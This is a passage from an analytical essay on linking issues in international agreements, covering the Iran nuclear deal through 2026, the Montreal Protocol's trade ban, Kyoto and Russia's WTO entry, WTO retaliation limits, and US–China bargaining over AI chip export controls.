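Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden could not give. It also wanted the United States to remove the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, from its list of terrorist organisations. This time it was Iran that raised terrorism, an issue the original deal had deliberately left out.

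Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then denied inspectors access to the bombed sites. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany began the snapback procedure, and UN sanctions returned a month later. The three countries' power to restore the sanctions would have expired on October 18. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

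### The 2026 war and the talks since

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and Iran tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). A ceasefire followed on April 8 and a memorandum to end the war on June 18. The memorandum covered more than the 2015 deal had. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, and the strait would reopen. The two governments gave themselves until August 17 to negotiate a final agreement but missed the deadline.

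On November 12 Trump said that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle activity at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran is believed to store uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked for access to count the uranium. Iran refuses to send it abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December Iran's foreign minister said that his country did not trust the United States but was ready to negotiate if it showed sincerity.

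### Scope, presidential power and expiry dates

Trump could leave the deal without Congress's approval because the American commitment rested on executive action. The laws behind many of the sanctions remained in force, and presidents used waivers to suspend the sanctions. The United States had promised to seek repeal of those laws, but not until October 2023, eight years into the deal. When Trump refused to certify the deal in 2017, Congress could have reimposed the sanctions through a fast procedure but did not. The deal might well have survived 2018 if leaving had required a vote in Congress, although some members may have held back from reimposing sanctions in 2017 because they expected Trump to decide.

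Approval by Congress would not have guaranteed the deal's survival. The Senate had approved the INF Treaty, and Trump withdrew from that too. Congress would also have been reluctant to approve a deal that ignored so much of what its members disliked about Iran. To that extent, the deal's narrow scope contributed to its weak legal basis.

The expiry dates were a separate weakness. In the earlier example, the limit was worth 12 and cheating gained 10, but this assumed that the limit would never expire. With ten years left, its benefits are worth 10.7, but with five years left they are worth only 8.1, so a government that complied at first would later cheat. If both sides know the final year, each may also expect the other to cheat then, and so have less reason to cooperate in earlier years.

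Trump worried instead that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then expand its programme legally. Obama had answered in 2015 that Iran would still be bound by its promise never to build a bomb, and that a later president would know far more about its programme. The caps on enrichment level and stockpile would have lasted until January 2031, so leaving in 2018 because they would eventually expire meant losing them much sooner.

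The talks of April 2018 offer the best evidence for separating the effect of the deal's expiry dates from that of its limited scope. If the American officials described the talks accurately, the missing limits on missiles were not the main obstacle. Because the deal did not cover missiles, Europe and the United States could threaten sanctions over them without Iran's consent and without breaking the deal. They could not extend the nuclear limits that way, because Iran had agreed to the dates on which those limits would expire. However, the issue of Iran's regional conduct remained unsettled, and Trump might have left the deal whatever the Europeans offered.

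### Would a broader deal have lasted longer?

A deal that also restrained Iran's missiles and its allies would have answered several of Trump's objections and might have won enough support to become a treaty. Mike Pompeo, his secretary of state, proposed a similar deal on May 21, 2018. The Iran Primer's *Pompeo Issues Demands for New Iran Deal* lists twelve demands, nine of them on matters other than the nuclear programme. In return, Pompeo offered to end the main parts of every American sanction and restore diplomatic relations, preferably through a treaty. Iran rejected the demands immediately, according to The Washington Times (2018). But the demands included an end to all enrichment, which Iran had refused for years, so we cannot tell from its rejection whether it would have accepted limits on its missiles or its role in Yemen for a larger reward.

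Later talks suggest that a broad agenda was itself a problem. By June 2026, shortly before the memorandum, Trump's second administration was negotiating about enrichment, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of nuclear sites and snap inspections (Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks*, 2026). It had returned to a nuclear agenda despite having strong reasons to avoid repeating Obama's deal. But two wars had changed what each side wanted, so this is weak evidence about what Iran would have accepted in 2015.

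A broader deal would also have had more ways to fail. Suppose it covered four issues, each with an independent 10% chance a year of a dispute serious enough to end the whole agreement. The chance of collapse in any year would be 34%. The parties could reduce that risk by letting each part survive the failure of the others, but then the nuclear limits would gain less protection from the rest of the package.

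Iranian records could show whether the leadership ever considered limits on missiles in exchange for wider sanctions relief, and how much relief it would have wanted. On the American side, it would help to know how many senators who opposed the 2015 deal had privately committed to vote for a broader one with the same expiry dates. If few would have voted for it, adding missiles and regional conflicts would have made the deal harder to reach without making the next president much less likely to abandon it.

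## The Montreal Protocol and the WTO: linkage written into the rules

The Iran deal set out in advance how UN sanctions would return if the agreement was broken. The 1987 Montreal Protocol also fixed a penalty in advance, but for countries that refused to join. The protocol is a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Its members may not trade in those chemicals with non-members. This is participation linkage, but the trade at stake is mostly in the chemicals that the treaty controls.

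### The ban on trade with outsiders

The current version of the protocol's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-members in January 1993. The original version, also published by UNEP, applied the export ban only to developing-country members. Members later banned imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. They also agreed to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent.

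A less obvious rule gave exporting countries a reason to recruit new members. The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that from 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member had to count all 100 as its own consumption, but would count only 80 if the customer joined.

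A country outside the treaty could avoid the trade ban by making the same cuts as the members and submitting data to prove it. It could not have won an exemption by offering cheap oil or a military base, and no member could lift the ban alone without breaking the treaty. That made the ban much harder to bargain away than an export control run by one government.

### Why the threat worked

Every country benefits from the ozone layer, including those that do nothing to protect it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) argues that a treaty must first deal with countries that stay out, because a country can avoid any obligation by not joining or by withdrawing. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members, which made staying out increasingly expensive as membership grew.

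Suppose phasing out CFCs costs a country 4 a year, and losing all its foreign trade in the banned goods would cost it 10. If members account for 30% of that trade, staying out costs only 3 and the country does not join. If they account for half, staying out costs 5 and it joins. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, so once enough countries have joined, the rest have good reason to join too.

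The threat also had to be believable. Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, and harsher sanctions hurt them more, so a threat severe enough to work may not be believed. CFCs were an exception because of what economists call leakage. When members cut production, factories elsewhere could expand to supply them, which would undo part of the environmental benefit and take business from the members' own companies. Banning trade with outsiders prevented this, so members had their own reasons to carry out the threat. Barrett points out that leakage makes it harder for any country to act alone but makes a collective threat more credible.

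If a threat is credible and severe enough, nobody tests it. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) says the protocol's sanctions were so credible "that they never had to be used". The bans on the chemicals did take legal effect on schedule, so the claim can only mean that no important country stayed outside the protocol to suffer from them. By 1997 the protocol had 163 members, and the OECD found no significant producer or consumer among the 24 countries that had not joined. But the sanctions would also have gone unused if every country had wanted to join anyway.

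South Korea's decision is better evidence that the threat mattered. The country's output of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and staying outside the treaty put its access to the American and European markets at risk. It joined in 1992, although early estimates put the cost of adapting far above the aid it could expect.

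Part of that threat turned out to be unenforceable. In 1993 the treaty's technical experts reported that no test could show whether a manufacturer had cleaned electronics with CFCs, and members dropped the idea of banning goods on that basis. South Korea had already joined by then. A threat can work before anyone knows whether it can be carried out, but a government that had waited for the experts' report would have had less to fear.

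Barrett also argues that a treaty able to deter countries from staying out can easily deter cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider, and smaller breaches need only smaller punishments. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, it faced an implicit threat of trade restrictions, which Barrett writes was effective. The OECD's account suggests that the restrictions threat worked slowly and with help. Russia was still in breach in 1996, members recommended financial assistance, and Russia restricted its own exports. Smugglers were also moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year.

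### Money and cheap substitutes

The trade ban alone did not bring in most poor countries. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of the phase-out. The protocol already gave developing countries ten more years than rich countries to comply, but India and China still refused to join without enough money.

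Countries with large home markets had less to lose from exclusion. In the earlier example, suppose a big country would lose only 5, not 10, if it were shut out of all trade. With phase-out costs of 4, it would join only after members accounted for 80% of its trade. If the fund paid 3 of the 4, the country would join at 20%. Once India and China were members, the remaining outsiders had far fewer places to trade.

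The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, plus $80 million for India and China's accession. Barrett (2008) reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks the payments also made the sanctions fair, because without them the treaty would have forced some countries to pay for protection they had little interest in.

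Some scholars attribute most of the protocol's success to economics. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out* calls the protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. Barrett accepts that the companies making the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones, and that conditions were unusually favourable. Substitutes became available sooner and cost less than almost anyone had predicted. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its production and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs.

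American policy fits this explanation. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously but voted 95 to 0 against the terms that became the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, according to sources quoted in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007). Fear of the trade ban cannot explain American support for Montreal, because the United States helped design the ban. Expected costs and benefits are a more likely reason.

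A trade penalty can bring countries into an agreement without leading them to adopt strict limits. In 1997, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to ban trade with non-members in methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers use, just as they had for CFCs. But they gave rich countries until 2005 to phase it out and allowed exemptions for critical uses, although their technical experts had found no significant obstacle to stricter controls.

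But the treaty also helped create the substitutes. American industries had insisted that no acceptable alternatives to CFCs existed. In 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, said it could sell replacements in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives, and the protocol provided those incentives by closing the market for the old chemicals. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the various measures. South Korea's case shows that the trade threat was effective, while money was important in getting India and China to join. Cheap substitutes best explain why members could keep tightening the limits after joining.

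### What Europe bought from Russia

The Kyoto Protocol capped the emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. It had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out, and it could take effect only if ratified by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced about 36%, refused in 2001, so Russia, with about 17%, could decide whether the treaty took effect.

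Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol involved informal negotiation linkage. Russia needed the European Union's agreement to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade. The two concluded their talks on May 21, 2004, and Putin said that day that the EU's willingness to compromise was bound to help Russia's attitude towards Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol in November, and it took effect in February 2005.

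The EU got a treaty in force, which made its own target and those of Japan and Canada legally binding, but it got almost no emission cuts from Russia. Russia had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and by 2005 they were 28.7% lower because its economy had shrunk, according to figures in Barrett. Russia could have raised emissions 40% from there and still complied. It could also sell unused allowances, known as "hot air", to countries that were over their limits. If those countries bought allowances instead of cutting emissions, Barrett warns, the treaty might not reduce global emissions at all.

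Russia therefore had something to gain from ratifying even without the EU's help on trade. The EU may have given that help in exchange for a step Russia would eventually have taken anyway, though after three years of delay European governments could not be sure of that.

Kyoto was also weak on compliance. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part, or refuse to take part, so the punishment worked only if the punished country consented. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above that level. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

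In December 2012, governments meeting in Doha agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020. Russia accepted no new target, objecting that the largest emitters would face no limits. It had made its refusal clear by 2011 and joined the WTO only in August 2012, so it did not wait for membership before refusing. The 2004 exchange failed to give Russia a reason to accept a second target. The EU had given its support in return for ratification alone, and it could not take that support back after Russia became a WTO member. In the repeated game described earlier, a concession of this kind does not increase what a country loses later by refusing to cooperate.

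### How the WTO confines retaliation

The WTO's own rules allow a penalty that continues until the offender complies. If a member breaks a trade rule and does not correct the breach, the injured country can ask for permission to suspend trade benefits of equal value. In 2003 the EU prepared tariffs on Florida citrus and other politically sensitive goods because the United States had kept illegal tariffs on steel. President George W. Bush, who faced an election the next year, lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. Barrett contrasts this with Kyoto, where a country at fault would have had to punish itself.

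The injured country must first seek to retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred. If that would be impracticable or ineffective, it can retaliate in other sectors under the same agreement. It can retaliate under a different agreement only if retaliation in those other sectors would also be impracticable or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough. The three main agreements cover goods, services and intellectual property. All goods count as one sector, which is why the EU could answer a steel tariff with a tariff on oranges.

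Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, tested the last of these options. The EU's import rules favoured bananas from former European colonies, and the WTO ruled against them in 1997. The United States, whose companies traded Latin American bananas, asked to retaliate for $520 million a year. In April 1999 the WTO allowed $191.4 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS27*, and the United States put heavy duties on European products such as handbags.

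Ecuador could not do the same. It bought little from Europe, and much of what it bought was machinery and materials for its own industries, so tariffs would have hurt Ecuador more than the EU. It therefore asked to suspend obligations on services and intellectual property as well, for a total of $450 million (WTO, *EC – Bananas III (Ecuador)*, 2000). In May 2000 it received permission for $201.6 million, which would have allowed it, for example, to stop protecting the rights of European record producers.

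Ecuador never used this permission. It settled with the EU on April 30, 2001, less than three weeks after the United States did. American duties were already in force, so we cannot tell how much Ecuador's threat contributed to the settlement. Ecuador reopened the dispute in November 2006, and in 2008 a WTO panel again found the EU in breach, according to the Daily Guide's *EU Loses WTO Battle* (2008). Permission to retaliate across agreements gave a small country a usable threat, but the parties did not agree on lower banana tariffs until December 2009, almost fourteen years after the original complaint.

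These limits make trade disputes less likely to spread. Arbitrators cut the American and Ecuadorian requests by more than half, and a country must stop retaliating once the other side complies. A government also cannot ask the WTO for permission to punish a breach of another kind of agreement, such as a climate treaty or an AI agreement, and imposing tariffs without permission would break WTO rules unless an exception applied. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's ban plainly conflicts with the WTO's principle of non-discrimination. The OECD is more cautious, because an exception might cover the ban. No country had brought a case by 1997, and few had reason to, because almost every country was in the protocol.

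### The national security exception

WTO members can avoid these limits by invoking national security. The main agreement on goods lets a member take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests (Conconi 2001, *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*). The clause applies to nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or other emergencies in international relations. Governments disagree about who decides whether a measure qualifies.

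In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that panels could check whether an emergency existed when a government invoked the security exception. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself. In December 2022, panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify for the exception. The United States said it would not remove them and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had had too few members to hear appeals since 2019.

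The security exception matters for AI because governments usually justify export controls on advanced chips as security measures. Retaliation under the ordinary WTO rules is limited to an approved value and must end when the other side complies. A security measure has neither limit, so a government can keep it indefinitely or relax it in return for something unrelated. Offering such a deal is evidence that the measure was never necessary for security, but a WTO panel's ruling to that effect would have little force against a government that rejects the panel's authority.

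### When trade helps an environmental agreement

Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, show why it could be a mistake for governments to follow the Montreal Protocol's example and tie trade to every difficult agreement. Their model has three identical countries that trade with each other and share the same pollution. They compare a world where countries can sign separate agreements on trade and pollution with one where a country must accept both or neither, which they call a tie-in. They then ask whether any country would leave an agreement that covers all three countries and both issues.

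The table gives the payoff to a country that is considering leaving, in two of the calculated cases. Imports make up a large share of traded goods in one case and a small share in the other, where pollution damage also rises more steeply with emissions.

| What happens | Trade matters a lot | Trade matters little |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on trade and pollution | 0.722 | 0.907 |
| It leaves only the pollution agreement, and the others continue | 0.742 | 0.936 |
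| It leaves both agreements, and the others continue both | 0.642 | 0.923 |
| It leaves both agreements, and the others keep only trade | 0.607 | 0.859 |

When trade matters a lot, linking it to the pollution agreement helps keep countries in the agreement. Without the link, a country gains by leaving the agreement and keeping its trade, because the other two countries still do slightly better by continuing to limit pollution between themselves. With the link, a country that left would have to give up trade too, and its payoff would fall to 0.642, so it stays.

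Linking the trade and pollution agreements does harm when trade matters little. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923, which is better than cooperating, provided the other two countries keep cutting pollution. Without linkage, they would drop the pollution agreement and keep the trade agreement. The deserter would then get only 0.859, which is low enough to deter it from leaving. With linkage, the other two cannot keep the trade agreement without the pollution agreement. They prefer keeping both to losing both, so they keep cutting pollution and the deserter gets 0.923.

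Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-ins suit environmental problems whose stakes are small compared with trade, and are more likely to obstruct agreement on larger ones such as climate change. They also tested 190 combinations of the two features that differ between these cases. The tie-in changed the outcome in 37% of them, and in about nine-tenths of those it made the full agreement stable. Because the combinations are assumptions rather than real negotiations, these percentages are not evidence that tie-ins usually work. Some results also depend on how countries divide the gains. Under two other bargaining rules, the tie-in makes no difference in the case where trade matters a lot.

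Linking two agreements can also reduce participation in the one used as the reward. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2003) study countries that vote on whether to link an environmental agreement to another one, such as joint research. Suppose four countries would join the environmental agreement alone and ten would join the research agreement alone, but only seven would accept both together. Linkage would add three countries to the environmental agreement but lose three from the research agreement. The countries may therefore reject linkage, even though it would protect the environment better.

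Under Conconi and Perroni's distinction, a trade tie-in could work for some AI agreements and not others. A duty to report accidents is a small burden compared with losing access to a large market, so a tie-in might well secure it. A tie-in might not secure a cap on the most powerful systems if governments believe that leadership in AI is worth more than the trade they would lose.

### Fixed penalties and improvised exchanges

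The Montreal Protocol and the EU's exchange with Russia both used trade to bring countries into an environmental treaty, but they created different incentives. A country facing the Montreal ban knew the penalty in advance and could avoid it only by cutting its use of the chemicals. Russia faced no fixed penalty, so it could delay ratifying to see what the EU would offer. The ban also gave countries a reason to stay in the treaty, because any that left would lose their trade, whereas the EU's concession stopped being an incentive once Russia had ratified.

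The penalty's connection to the subject of the treaty also mattered. Members had a reason to enforce a ban on trade in CFCs because it protected their own cuts. If the penalty had been a ban on buying wheat, enforcing it would only have raised their food prices, and wheat exporters would have pressed for its removal. The banana and steel disputes suggest that a penalty can work without such a close connection if rules limit its size and end it when the offender complies. Losing access to chips would be a closely related penalty for refusing to join a compute agreement.

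Two environmental treaties are a small sample, and CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels. In 2008, Barrett proposed that governments deal with some industrial greenhouse gases separately, in an agreement modelled on Montreal. The protocol's members did this in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, and banned trade in them with countries outside the agreement. They have not attempted the same for carbon dioxide, which comes from making almost everything that countries trade.

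## AI chip export controls in US–China trade bargaining, 2022 to 2026

China knows that the American controls on AI chips, unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, depend on a single government. The United States at first refused to discuss the controls with China. In 2025 it gave up some of them in exchange for rare earths, and in November 2026 it added new ones a few days before a summit.

### "Not negotiable"

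In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives mainly military reasons. It says China used these technologies to produce advanced weapons, speed up military planning and decisions, and commit human rights abuses. One official added that China was using its supercomputers to monitor its citizens.

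The announcement does not cover AI accidents or developers losing control of their systems. Any assessment of whether Washington later traded away the purpose of the controls should therefore consider military security first. The Biden administration also had the broader aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible" over China in advanced technology, and it called export controls a "new strategic asset" for doing so, according to TechCentral's *Trump U-turn on Nvidia spurs talk of grand bargain with China* (2025).

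Chinese leaders asked Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, for relief from the export controls when she visited Beijing in August 2023. "Of course, I said no," she told reporters, according to *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (McDonald, 2023). "We don't negotiate on matters of national security." She did agree to exchange information about the controls with the Chinese government, which she hoped would improve compliance. Some members of Congress objected even to that. Before the trip, they had urged her in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee to say publicly that the controls were non-negotiable and that China should expect more of them.

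Raimondo repeated the position in a phone call with her Chinese counterpart, according to Delaney's *US tells China hi-tech trade limits are 'not negotiable'*. Her department called its approach "small-yard, high-fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. This was an attempt at insulation, since controlling only a few goods should make security less of an issue in other trade disputes.

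China made the link anyway in December 2024, when it banned exports of several critical minerals to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The ban covered gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in products from chips to military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. As with New START and Ukraine, one government's refusal to link two issues could not stop the other from linking them.

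### The H20 and the magnets

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had made its H20 chip to comply with American rules on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 there too. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. After the London talks, the United States said it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to rare earths.

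Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied to Congress in June that this was a "quid pro quo". Asked whether the administration would relax the controls on advanced chips, he said it had "done just the opposite", citing the restriction on the H20. But later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in an interview with Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures". In early July, the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software that it had lifted recent restrictions on them, apparently under the same agreement (The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*).

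On July 14, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China again. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick said, referring to rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted (Malay Mail, 2025). Bessent now described the H20 control as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A week later, Lutnick said that talks in Stockholm would cover where to draw the line on export controls in general (Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick*, 2025).

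These remarks leave little doubt that the administration used the H20 control for bargaining. They are weaker evidence that it imposed the control in April for that purpose, because officials may prefer to describe a concession as planned. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump on July 10. Rhodium Group, a research firm, says Nvidia went from being the chief target of the controls to their "chief influencer". If Huang's arguments persuaded Trump, China's magnets may have mattered less than Lutnick suggested.

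In August the administration made sales of Nvidia's and AMD's lower-end AI chips to China conditional on the companies giving the US government 15% of the revenue. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025). Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) expected it to be a one-off measure that had grown out of the trade talks.

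In August, Bessent also said that the United States could negotiate over the H20 because the chip raised no national security issues (Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025)). In June, when he wanted to show Congress that the administration was being tough, he had called it "a very upper-end chip". If his August statement was right, the April restriction had protected very little; otherwise, the administration had accepted some military risk in July to obtain magnets.

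Accepting that risk could have been reasonable. Manufacturers use rare earths in aircraft as well as cars, so a steady supply is partly a security interest, and Washington may have given up a smaller security interest for a larger one. The revenue share is harder to defend on security grounds, because a chip is just as useful to the Chinese army whether or not Nvidia pays the US government 15% of its price.

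### The November 2025 deal

The truce over rare earths nearly collapsed that autumn. On September 30 the Bureau of Industry and Security published its affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half-owned by listed organisations. On October 9 China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened a 100% import tax in response. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to de-escalate.

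The White House fact sheet lists ten Chinese actions and four American ones. The affiliates rule comes third on the American list, after two tariff concessions and before a pause in measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding. The rule is the only export control the United States agreed to suspend. China's more varied list includes soybean purchases, action against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, the end of investigations into American chip companies, and renewed exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a maker of basic chips.

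| Measure | Term in the White House text | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended for one year from November 10, 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Higher US "reciprocal" tariffs | Suspended until November 10, 2026 | Tariff relief lasts until January 10, 2027 |
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended, with no end date given | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
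| China's curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony | General licences for US users, with no end date given | Ban suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's purchases of US soybeans | 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, then at least 25 million a year until 2028 | Commitment runs until 2028 |

The White House said the general licences amounted to the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. China gave up less than that, because it suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States only until November 27, 2026, and the ban would return unless China extended the suspension.

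The fact sheet does not mention AI chips. Trump said after the meeting that he had discussed them with Xi and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying "a lot of the chips", though not the new Blackwell generation (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Trump boasts after 'amazing' meeting with Xi*). The two governments were therefore bargaining over chips partly outside the written terms, which later made it hard to say what each had promised.

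The United States suspended the affiliates rule after about six weeks. Having traded it away so quickly makes the rule look like a bargaining chip, but Washington may simply have misjudged China's reaction. The Straits Times notes that Chinese export controls helped pressure the United States to back down that year. If American officials had expected China's October controls, they might not have published the rule.

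A year later the rule was still not in force, but it had not been withdrawn. Negotiators held an eighth round of trade talks in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security again gave no reason for the two-month extension in November, but it said it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking, so it was not treating the rule as abandoned.

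The Chinese commerce ministry was more open about the connection. It said it was carrying out the consensus of the September talks when it extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, Xinhua reports. It did the same for measures against 11 organisations on its "unreliable entity list" (Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026)). Short extensions suit both governments if neither trusts the other very far, because each keeps a threat it can soon carry out, but they are less useful to companies deciding where to build factories.

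### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. Washington later cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). That would have allowed sales of roughly 750,000 chips. But in July 2026 an American trade official said that very few H200s had gone to China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

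The main defence of selling chips to China is that the sales increase American leverage. A new ban would not hurt China if it bought no American chips, but if its companies had built their software and data centres around them, the ban would hurt it every year that supplies stopped. In the repeated game, sales therefore raise the yearly loss *g*. Selling an older generation also lets the United States keep the best chips for itself and its allies, while taking customers from Chinese chipmakers that might otherwise use the income to catch up.

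This argument is reasonable, and it answers the objection that any sale gives up US leverage. The United States can stop supplying chips after a sale, whereas the EU's help with Russia's WTO membership gave it no further leverage once Russia had joined. Chips already delivered would keep working, so the leverage would come mainly from replacements, spare parts and the next generation of chips.

Chip sales give Washington leverage only if China allows itself to become dependent on them. Rhodium Group pointed out in 2025 that the administration's hope of keeping China "hooked" on American technology conflicted with China's effort to free itself from such dependence. China's blocking of H200 imports supports this view. Its customs officers may have been protecting domestic chipmakers, and Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips, but in either case the licences gave Washington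 very little that it could threaten to withdraw.

Washington's conduct had also given China a reason to refuse. To use illustrative numbers again, if access to American chips is worth 2 a year to China, and China gives each year's benefits 0.8 times the weight of the year before, secure future access is worth 8 today. It is worth only about 1.3 if China thinks there is a 50% chance each year that Washington will cut supplies off for good. Washington had barred the H20 in April and allowed it again in July, and it could bar the H200 just as quickly. By treating the controls as tradeable, the United States had made both its restrictions and its offers of supply less certain.

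### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also legally rent the best American chips by the hour in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that rented overseas capacity would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule to control remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply these chips to any data centre in the world that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

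The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is each chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, summed over all the chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

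Each Chinese company that Washington had approved for the H200 could buy about a hundred times this amount directly. Despite this apparent inconsistency, both policies require a licence. The administration perhaps cared more about deciding who got compute than about capping how much Chinese companies had. But deciding case by case also gives a government more to offer in a negotiation.

The rule requires a further licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are made. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The department also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to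 the United States. Such restrictions would link trade to enforcement by penalising third countries that fail to police chips.

The rule tightened some controls, but it also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had announced in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

The department again gave security reasons for the rule, naming weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as dangers of letting China train and run advanced models on American chips. The administration also had political reasons to act that week. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and lawyers expected Congress to scrutinise the administration's handling of chip smuggling. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to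 a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

### An administration divided

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." By naming other authors, the bureau may have been distancing itself from the rule.

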